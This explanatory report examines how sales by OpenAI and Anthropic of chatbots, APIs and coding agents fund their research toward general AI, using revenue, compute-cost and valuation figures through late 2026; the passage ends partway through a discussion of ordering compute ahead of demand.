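# How revenue from today's AI products finances and shapes the path to general AI systems

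## What are AI labs selling, and what are they trying to build?

A general system, also known as artificial general intelligence or AGI, is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, rather than one narrow task such as recognising faces or playing chess. Several companies whose stated purpose is to build one also sell chatbots and programming tools. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the combined revenue of the two biggest sellers, OpenAI and Anthropic, at a rate of about $105 billion a year in August 2026. Both are frontier labs, meaning they train models at or near the highest capability of the time. Google, Meta and SpaceX run frontier labs inside larger businesses.

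The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system's inner workings and exam scores don't matter. Taken literally, the definition also covers jobs such as plumbing and nursing. OpenAI has also described AGI in other ways. In July 2019 its co-founder Greg Brockman described a system that masters a field to the level of a world expert, and masters more fields than any one person can. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's public definition covered only cognitive tasks and required a system only to match people at most of them. Such differences became important once money depended on them, as it did in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

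### The products

Labs sell their models in three main ways, often using the same model for all three. The most familiar is the chat subscription, a monthly fee for fuller use of an assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Most people who use these assistants pay nothing. In March 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and over 50 million paying subscribers, or roughly one subscriber for every eighteen users, according to Webull's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*.

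Businesses and programmers can instead use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text to a model and receive text back. They build the product and pay the lab according to use.

Coding agents are the newest of the three and have grown fastest. A coding agent is a model that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little supervision, so one instruction from a programmer can trigger many calls to the model. OpenAI sells one called Codex. Anthropic's is Claude Code, which went on public sale in mid-2025 and had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

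### What a model costs to make and to run

Suppose a small lab sells $100 million of AI services in a year and spends $40 million on chip time for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, is 60 percent. That year the lab also spends $80 million on research compute, which is chip time for experiments, generating data, and training, the process that sets a model's internal numbers from large amounts of text and other material. Only $8 million of this goes to the final training run, which produces the released model. The lab is $20 million short before paying salaries, and investors have to cover the gap.

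The proportions in the example are realistic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. Final runs took 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. The final runs' share of the actual computation is probably higher than their share of spending, because chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments. Even so, the published cost of "training a model" usually leaves out most of what the model cost to develop. The example assumes a higher margin than OpenAI has recently had. Sacra, a firm that estimates the finances of private companies, puts OpenAI's gross margin at 33 percent,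 after inference costs of $8.4 billion in 2025.

"Compute" means the computing power of AI chips. People measure it in money, electric power, or equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their capacity from cloud companies, much of it through compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease capacity in future years. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business (OpenAI, 2025).

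### Why two labs' revenue figures do not match up

A headline about a lab's revenue may refer to recognised revenue or run-rate revenue. Recognised revenue is the sales a company has booked in a past period under accounting rules. Run-rate revenue, also called annualised revenue, is recent revenue scaled up to a year. According to a Reuters Breakingviews report that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic calculates its run-rate revenue by multiplying the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and monthly subscription income by 12, then adding the results.

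Run rate and recognised revenue are nearly equal for a company that grows slowly, but they can differ by a factor of two for a frontier lab. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, while its revenue for the year was $4.5 billion. OpenAI took in $13.1 billion in 2025, and its run rate reached $25 billion by the following February, according to press reports collected by The Daily Upside. Growth alone produces gaps of this size. A run rate that climbs at a constant percentage rate from $1 billion to $9 billion over twelve months yields only about $3.6 billion in sales. Run rate is the better guide to how fast a lab is selling now, assuming customers who pay by use keep buying, but of the two, only recognised revenue could have paid for research in 2025.

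The labs also differ in how they record sales through cloud companies, which resell the models to their own customers. Under gross booking, a lab counts the customer's full payment as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. Under net booking, it counts only the share it keeps. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna says the choice depends on who is the "principal" in the sale, meaning who controls the client relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal and books gross, while OpenAI books some of its partner sales net.

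Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic gives its cloud partners about half of the gross margin on sales made through them. On a $100 purchase with a 60 percent gross margin, Anthropic would book $100 in revenue, pay $40 for compute and $30 to the partner, and keep $30. Before 2026, OpenAI booked $20 in revenue from a $100 purchase through Microsoft, paid none of the compute costs, and kept the full $20. Anthropic would therefore book five times as much revenue as OpenAI on a purchase of the same size, but keep one and a half times as much money.

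How much this distorts the totals depends on how much business goes through partners. Epoch AI estimates that cloud companies sold roughly $1 billion of Anthropic's services in 2025 and kept $360 million of that. If Anthropic kept a similar amount after paying for compute, net booking would have lowered its revenue for the year by about a seventh, which is substantial but far too small to explain a twofold difference between companies. The comparison has since become harder because, under an April 2026 agreement, Microsoft no longer gives OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models, so those sales now add nothing to OpenAI's revenue.

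### How a research non-profit came to sell products

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described its research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and encouraged its staff to publish their work. Donors including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel had pledged $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

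The need for computing power overturned that expectation. The researchers found that the most impressive systems used the most computing power, and by March 2019 they expected to need billions of dollars. OpenAI therefore set up a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control (OpenAI, 2019). Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times their stake, and anything beyond the cap would go to the non-profit. The company had about 100 employees and nothing to sell. It intended to concentrate on research, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to produce a return only after it had built a safe AGI. Altman, its chief executive, openly admitted at about this time that there was no business model. The AI Now Institute (2024), a critic of the large technology companies, takes the admission as sincere and attributes it to the period, when interest rates were very low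 and investors had become used to backing scale and grandeur ahead of sound business plans.

Four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. In OpenAI's announcement, Brockman (2019) wrote that "the most obvious way to cover costs is to build a product", but he rejected the idea because it "would mean changing our focus". OpenAI would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. He told Fortune (2019) that the licensing was meant "to fund our efforts to build AGI" and that OpenAI would refuse any licence that went against its mission.

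Less than eleven months later, in June 2020, OpenAI released a product, an API to models from its GPT-3 family, which could attempt almost any task in English from a written instruction and a few examples. OpenAI (2020) explained that commercial products were "one of the ways to make sure we have enough funding to succeed". It added that the API had sharpened its focus on general-purpose technology, nearly the opposite of what Brockman had feared. An API lies somewhere between licensing and a finished product, because OpenAI kept working on one general model and left the applications to its customers. In Fortune (2020), Altman also said that selling software would show how useful the technology really was, which academic benchmarks could not. Three months after releasing the API, OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft as well.

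ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI built it from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year, training it further on conversations and human rankings of its replies. OpenAI (2022) released it free as a research preview to collect users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses, and did not mention income in the launch post. You and Bye put OpenAI's revenue at $28 million for 2022, which includes ChatGPT's first month, and its run rate at $1 billion during 2023. Comparing a full year's revenue with a run rate overstates the growth, but it was large by any measure. Heeter, Efrati and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Tops $1.6 Billion as Customers Shrug Off CEO Drama* that the run rate passed $1.6 billion towards the end of 2023.

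### The AGI clause

For years, Microsoft's contract gave it commercial rights to OpenAI's technology only until AGI arrived, so the two companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose to settle the question, and until October 2025 OpenAI alone could declare that AGI had arrived. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might do so early.

In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft tied the definition of AGI to profit in an agreement they did not publish. The Information described the terms in December 2024, based on documents OpenAI had distributed to investors. According to this account, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled,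 about $100 billion in all. This made the 2019 cap on those investors' profits part of the test for AGI. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the contract also kept wording similar to that in OpenAI's charter about outperforming people at most commercially valuable work.

That addition protected Microsoft by making an early declaration very hard to justify, since OpenAI was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. But the condition is a poor description of a general system, because a lab could build one and earn little from it if rivals pushed prices down or the lab kept it for internal use. The word "ability" also meant that someone would have had to judge what a system could earn before it had earned it.

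Later agreements removed the difficulty in stages. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. Until AGI, those rights would be exclusive and Azure would be the only cloud offering OpenAI's API. If the panel confirmed that AGI had arrived, the revenue-sharing agreement would end, and if it did so before the end of 2030, Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. In February 2026 the companies stated that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. Then, on April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. The news report *OpenAI ends its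 exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the percentage as 20. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied. OpenAI did not mention AGI in the April announcement, so this is an inference, but a strong one, because with dates and a cap in place, a declaration of AGI would no longer change what either company pays. OpenAI did not explain whether the expert panel still has a say over the research methods. Sacra's autumn 2026 account gives the same dates and cap.

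### Money, direction and time

The charter anticipates a need for "substantial resources", and product sales now supply a good part of them. You and Bye describe a compute feedback loop, in which better models earn more revenue, revenue buys more compute, and compute makes better models. If the loop is strong, selling chatbots brings general systems closer. Its strength depends on what else limits the work. Labs also advance through algorithmic progress, which means using better methods to get the same capability from less compute, and money may do less to speed that up. The effect of product sales also depends on what would have happened without them. Labs might have grown more slowly or raised the money elsewhere. Chips and money could also have piled up unused for training, a condition known as a compute overhang, which makes a sudden jump in capability possible later.

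Brockman's worry about focus raises the separate question of whether paying customers draw research towards the systems they want to buy and away from others that might matter more for a general system, or for a safe one. The answers to both questions affect safety time, meaning the time left for safety work before systems of a given capability exist, compared with the time that work needs. Revenue could reduce safety time by helping labs build those systems sooner. It could also speed up safety work, if wide use exposes faults early and sales pay for safety research.

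## How much do the products earn, and how much of the research do they pay for?

OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of $2.1 billion at the start of 2024. You and Bye estimate that it reached $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion that August. Companies usually grow more slowly as they get bigger, but these two grew faster. Their run rate tripled in 2024, rose more than fourfold in 2025, and in the first eight months of 2026 grew at a pace that would multiply it by 7.5 over a full year. Growth may have begun to slow during 2026, since the run rate nearly doubled to about $55 billion in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. The evidence for this is weak, because press reports give only rough dates and amounts.

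Few other companies earn this much from models. Developers with no other large business, such as the French company Mistral, each had annualized revenue below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

OpenAI sold more than Anthropic until 2026. Its annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts the $65 billion to about $5.4 billion a month. Part of Anthropic's lead comes from counting the full value of sales made through partners as revenue, including the partners' share.

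Anthropic has since applied to sell shares to the public, so its accounts can now be compared with its run rates. Its recognised revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the application. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added results for July to September 2026. Revenue for those three months was $16.956 billion, up from $11.555 billion in the previous quarter and $1.382 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue in the July to September quarter was therefore 3.7 times that of all of 2025.

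OpenAI has filed no public accounts, and its figures reach the public through investors and journalists. Its quarterly revenue first reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up nearly 50 percent from the second quarter and almost three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Its adjusted operating loss for the same quarter was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026).

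OpenAI's run rate is harder to pin down. In September 2026 many outlets gave it as $70 billion. Axios then reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) cites The Wall Street Journal for a run rate of about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI disputes that its growth has stalled and describes itself as "rapidly growing". Even a flat run rate of $50 billion would bring in $12.5 billion every three months, 25% more than OpenAI booked from July to September.

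The two labs had about equal revenue in September by Anthropic's way of counting, since Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion. The lower OpenAI figure is still the right one for a research budget, because partners kept the other $20 billion that customers paid.

### Who the customers are

Businesses supply 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to PitchBook (2026), a company that collects data on private firms. Parekh credits Anthropic's growth to Claude Code and to Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. More than 1,900 of them paid over $1 million, and about 250 paid over $10 million.

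Anthropic also reports a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that customers who were already buying a year earlier now spend around nine times as much. Such jumps are possible because customers pay by use. A firm that buys ordinary software pays for each employee, so its bill stops growing when everyone has a licence, but a firm that runs agents all day pays for all the text they read and write. The customer base was narrow until recently, however. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers.

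OpenAI depends more on individual subscribers than Anthropic does. If each of the 50 million subscribers it reported in March 2026 paid $20 a month, they would bring in $12 billion a year, about half of the $25 billion run rate it had reached in February. This is a rough estimate, because some plans cost less and others far more. OpenAI is now competing with Anthropic for business customers. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter to better models, steep price cuts and a greater focus on agents that automate customers' work.

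### Did coding agents cross a threshold?

You and Bye suggest that the 2026 acceleration came from coding agents, which they think reached a critical level of usefulness around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They compare it to the arrival of ChatGPT, which together with GPT-4 multiplied OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023. Growth then slowed in 2024, when revenue tripled. On this reading, revenue jumps when models become good enough for a new kind of work, and growth slows once most of the people who want that work done have signed up.

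Anthropic's quarterly accounts fit the proposed date well. Its growth slowed through 2025, with revenue rising about 109 percent in the second quarter, 76 percent in the third and 48 percent in the fourth. Revenue then rose about 131 percent in the first quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after Opus 4.5, and 144 percent in the second. Growth fell to 47 percent in the third quarter, which also resembles the ChatGPT pattern.

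We can't tell from Anthropic's sales alone whether agents in general crossed a threshold in what they can do or Anthropic's agent was simply a success. OpenAI also sells a coding agent, but the company's revenue run rate rose from $25 billion in February to a little over $40 billion in August, without a leap like Anthropic's. OpenAI's agent may have become good enough later, or Anthropic may have taken customers who would otherwise have gone to OpenAI.

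Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, adds that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old, and he believes new models trigger growth. That is plausible, but the percentage would be the same if customers routinely switched to each new model and would otherwise have stayed with the old one.

The third-quarter slowdown is better evidence that the quality of the newest model matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes it to users disliking several Opus releases while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic reported that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts also took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If a few weaker releases can slow a lab's growth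 that much, then some of its research spending is needed to keep its existing customers, and it could not simply stop training new models and live on the income from old ones.

### Anthropic's budget for 2025

Epoch AI reconstructed Anthropic's 2025 spending from reports in The Information. Revenue was $4.5 billion, and a gross margin of 40 percent means that inference cost $2.7 billion. The remaining $1.8 billion would cover about 44 percent of the $4.1 billion spent on research compute, before staff and other expenses of $2.9 billion. Investors had to supply the missing $5.2 billion.

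Even 44 percent is a slight overestimate, because Anthropic's gross profit of $1.8 billion is calculated before subtracting its cloud partners' cut, which Futurum Group explains is recorded as a sales and marketing cost. Subtracting Epoch AI's estimate of the cut for 2025, $360 million, would lower the share of research compute that sales covered to 35 percent.

The accounts Anthropic later filed support these estimates on revenue and come close on compute. According to Dina, the draft listed revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and compute and infrastructure costs of $7.33 billion, about half a billion more than Epoch AI's two compute items combined. Sales covered 41 percent of research compute if that extra half billion was all research, and 33 percent if it was all inference. Total operating expenses were $12.65 billion, well above the estimated $9.7 billion, and the operating loss was $8.06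 billion. Much of the gap in expenses is probably pay in shares, which companies often leave out of the kind of projection Epoch AI worked from.

The same calculation works for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference and $5 billion on research compute in 2024, when its revenue was about $3.7 billion.

| Lab and period | Revenue ($m) | Inference ($m) | Left over ($m) | Research compute ($m) | Share of research compute covered |
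|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3,700 | 1,800 | 1,900 | 5,000 | 38% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,500 | 2,700 | 1,800 | 4,100 | 44% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 53 | 38 | 15 | 142 | 11% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 27 | 9 | 18 | 183 | 10% |

The Chinese figures are the most reliable, since they come from audited listings. OpenAI's come from documents it showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection. The documents spread some research costs over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed meant two. A longer spread would raise the research bill and lower the share that sales covered. These uncertainties don't change the general picture at the time, which is that customers paid for around two-fifths of research compute at the two labs with the most revenue and about a tenth at the two smaller ones.

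### How sales overtook compute spending at Anthropic

Anthropic reports compute and infrastructure as a single expense, so outsiders can't repeat the full calculation for 2026. They can still tell whether sales cover all of the research compute by comparing revenue with total compute spending. If R is revenue, I is spending on inference and D is spending on research compute, the share of research compute that sales cover is (R − I) / D. That share reaches 100 percent when R = I + D, however the lab divides its chips between customers and research.

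The table shows the two totals for each quarter. Some quarterly figures are calculated by subtraction, using the half-year totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and the nine-month totals from Sacra.

| Quarter | Revenue ($bn) | Compute and infrastructure ($bn) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
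| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | 0.68 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.05 | 2.95 | 0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | 1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | 2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 1.72 |

Anthropic's sales overtook its compute spending in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, but revenue grew faster. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $7.1 billion left after paying for all the compute it used for research and for serving customers. If about 60 percent of that compute went to research, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, sales covered the cost of research compute about 2.2 times, before deducting partners' share of revenue.

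The remaining costs came to slightly more than that $7.1 billion. Total operating expenses were $17.5 billion, and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. Nolan reports two explanations from Anthropic. One is a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which the quarter would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The other is compute that Anthropic rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. This compute cost $5 billion, about half of the quarter's compute bill, and accounts for most of the fall in revenue per dollar of compute from $2.08 to $1.72. Anthropic has signed very large commitments for future years partly to replace it.

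Headlines about Anthropic have reported much larger losses, such as $80 billion for the first half of 2026. These losses come almost entirely from the company's rising valuation. Anthropic had sold notes that convert into shares, and accounting rules count an increase in the notes' value as a loss. This loss uses no cash and is unrelated to the cost of research. Cash flow is a better guide here. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after consuming $2 billion in the same months of 2025.

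Comparing sales with compute expense would understate the compute spending of a company that bought its own data centres, because the purchase would count as an investment and be expensed only gradually. This has not mattered much so far because Anthropic rents its data centres, and Tully found only $482 million of capital spending in the first half of 2026. The comparison will become less reliable, since Anthropic has begun to buy chips for some data centres.

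Revenue per dollar of compute differs from gross margin because, as Sacra points out, the compute spending includes research. It does set a lower limit on the margin after the compute cost of serving customers. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent 48 cents on compute, including research, for each dollar of revenue, so that margin must have been above 52 percent. Before the accounts became public, PitchBook had put Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44 percent, which was too low unless it also counted costs other than compute.

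Anthropic has needed little of its investors' money so far. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so outside capital had paid for only about $10 billion of its spending to date. The rest was meant for compute it had yet to receive.

### OpenAI's larger gap

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion, its costs as $34 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it took in from all its customers.

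Sales covered 38 cents of every dollar OpenAI spent in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, which implies costs of about $20.9 billion, so sales covered 48 cents of every dollar spent. The share has risen, but the shortfall in dollars has widened. Anthropic, by its own adjusted measure, had a profit of about $2.5 billion in the same quarter, a margin of 15 percent. Companies choose what to leave out of adjusted figures, so the two measures may not match exactly, but no plausible difference in definitions would explain a gap of more than $13 billion between the two results.

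The two labs' different ways of booking partner sales don't explain the difference in their losses either. Gross booking raises revenue and expenses by the same amount, so it doesn't change the profit or loss. Comparing losses is therefore sounder than comparing run rates, as most headlines do.

OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2025 is not public, but it can be roughly estimated. Its total compute spending was $6.8 billion in 2024 and has grown about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI, which gives about $20 billion for 2025. Subtracting Sacra's estimate of $8.4 billion for inference leaves $12 billion for research. Sacra's estimated gross margin of 33 percent puts OpenAI's gross profit at $4.3 billion, or 36 percent of its research compute spending. This calculation builds one estimate on another, and the result could easily be off by a third. Still, it is close to the 38 percent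 for 2024, which suggests that OpenAI's sales and research spending had been growing at about the same rate, while Anthropic's sales were about to outgrow its research spending.

Differences between the two companies' customers probably explain part of this. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and OpenAI pays for the computing needed to answer their questions. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses that pay for what they use. OpenAI has also been cutting prices. It has not cut its research to match its revenue, and investors have kept paying the difference. Revenue covers a smaller share of OpenAI's research than of Anthropic's, but that is weak evidence of which company does more research.

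### What the research money goes on

Final training runs took only a small part of research compute spending, from about 10 percent at OpenAI to 23 percent at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, data generation, basic research and models that were never released. These shares are estimates, because labs rarely disclose how they divide their compute.

For OpenAI, Epoch AI added up the cost of the models released between early 2024 and early 2025, of which GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive. From satellite images and other evidence, it estimated that GPT-4.5's training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Mid-range values of 65,000 chips, 120 days and $2 give a cost of about $374 million. The highest values give about $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute. Even a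 large error in the estimate would therefore not change the conclusion that most of the money went elsewhere.

The MiniMax figure is less certain. Denain and Wu matched each company's reported spending to the models it released about three months later, and estimated the dollar cost of the computation behind those models. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40 percent of MiniMax's total, and they could only narrow its cost to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, in line with the other two labs. The 12 percent is a lower bound because they could not also subtract the Hailuo experiments from research spending.

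Final training runs are such a small part of a lab's spending that its sales can pay for them many times over while the lab as a whole loses money. If Anthropic's final runs took 10 percent of its research compute in 2025, they cost about $0.4 billion, and its gross profit of $1.8 billion would have covered them more than four times. A lab in that position could truthfully claim that its models earn back what they cost to train, but that would leave out the other 90 percent of its research compute and the cost of its researchers.

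Extra revenue therefore probably does more to let a lab try more ideas than to make its models bigger. If OpenAI split another $1 billion for research as it did in 2024, $100 million would go to final training runs and $900 million to the work that comes before them. The split could differ for new money, since a lab with sudden extra capacity might well choose one very large run. But normally most of the research money from customers goes into finding out which methods work, which is where algorithmic progress comes from.

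Rivals can learn some of those findings without paying for the research. Denain and Wu note that if exploration takes most of the money, a competitor who learns what worked could get the same result for a fraction of the original cost. Competitors can learn from published papers, rumours and distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. If followers do save on experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their research compute than they do at the frontier. This is true of MiniMax, at least with Hailuo included, but not of Z.ai. With only three companies to compare, it remains unclear how much of the research that OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers pay for also benefits rival AI companies.

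## How does revenue bring in outside money, and what if it falls short?

Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, and investors agreed to buy about $213 billion of its new shares over the full year. Customers have paid for most of Anthropic's work so far, so it needs the investors' money mainly to back its orders for future computing capacity. OpenAI spends about twice what it earns, so it also needs investors' money to pay its current bills.

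Labs can raise such sums because they have sales. In Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 podcast interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive explained in passing why no lab uses all its compute for training and ignores customers: "if they didn't get any revenue, they couldn't raise money" or buy more compute the next year. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI had nothing to sell, but investors who put in a hundred times as much want evidence that customers will pay.

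### How much shareholders paid in 2026

People who buy new shares are paying for profits they expect in later years, so an increase in sales can raise a company's value by much more than the increase itself. In May, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about 20 times its annualized revenue, which had passed $47 billion. If that ratio held, another $1 billion of yearly sales would add about $20 billion to Anthropic's value, and it could sell a twentieth of itself for about $1 billion more than before. Anthropic would have to spend part of the added sales on serving customers, but it could spend all of the added money from investors on research or new capacity.

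| Share sale in 2026 | Raised ($bn) | Value of company ($bn) | Run rate at about that time ($bn) | Value per dollar of run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | 30 | 380 | 9 (December) | 42 |
| OpenAI, March | 122 | 852 | 25 (February) | 34 |
| Anthropic, May | 65 | 965 | 47 (May) | 21 |
| Anthropic, November | 118 | 1,500 | 68 (third quarter times four) | 22 |
| OpenAI, November | 11 of 20 sought | 1,250 | 50 (September) | 25 |

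The February ratio is too high because Anthropic's sales had grown since December. OpenAI's ratios would be lower if it counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. These corrections bring the ratios closer together. Valuations rose with sales at both companies.

Better models could explain both the sales and the valuations. A correction to OpenAI's figures in October 2026 separates revenue from cash more clearly, because it lowered reported revenue without changing how much cash the company had. The Financial Times reported OpenAI's run rate as $50 billion instead of the widely quoted $70 billion. The difference was money that cloud partners had always kept. AI shares fell when the lower figure came out, though other worries contributed. A fund that tracks chip companies lost 16 percent between October 2 and October 20. *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese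 business outlet Yicai, lists slower sales growth at the leading labs, higher borrowing costs and doubts about whether such heavy spending could continue.

Anthropic sold shares to the public a month later. It had expected a price of $70 to $78 a share and got $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026). The initial public offering was the largest ever, passing the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the sale had closed and that the banks had bought all the extra shares their option allowed. Buyers paid $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. A private sale at the same price brought in another $26 billion, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing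 of initial public offering* (2026).

*Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares first traded at $111.50 on November 19. By early December they had closed at $119.68, according to *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic doesn't receive the gain in share price after its offering. Had it sold the same number of new shares at $119.68, it would have raised about $52 billion more. If the price lasts, it could raise money on better terms next time.

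OpenAI has had a harder time raising money this autumn. In October it wanted about $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion (吕). On November 6 it received $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and hoped for up to $9 billion more (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). By December 2 it had extended the round but still had only about $11 billion, a delay Pritchard attributes to investors being able to check OpenAI's price against Anthropic's published accounts (2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*). That $11 billion would cover about three months of losses at the third quarter's adjusted rate. OpenAI also raised $122 billion in March and plans to list its shares in 2027, so it is not about to run out of money, but investors now value it at less than it wanted because its results are weaker than Anthropic's.

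### Ordering computers before the customers arrive

A lab has to reserve data centres one to two years before it uses them, so it must guess its future sales. Amodei worked through this problem with Patel, starting from Anthropic's annual run rate of about $10 billion at the start of 2026. Anthropic's revenue had grown roughly tenfold in each of the previous three years. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring sales to $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, while fivefold growth, still extraordinary, would bring them to $250 billion.

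| Compute ordered for the end of 2027 | If sales reach $1,000bn a year | If sales reach $250bn a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000bn a year | Sales just cover the order | The lab is short by $750bn a year |
| $250bn a year | The lab is very profitable but turns customers away | Sales just cover the order |

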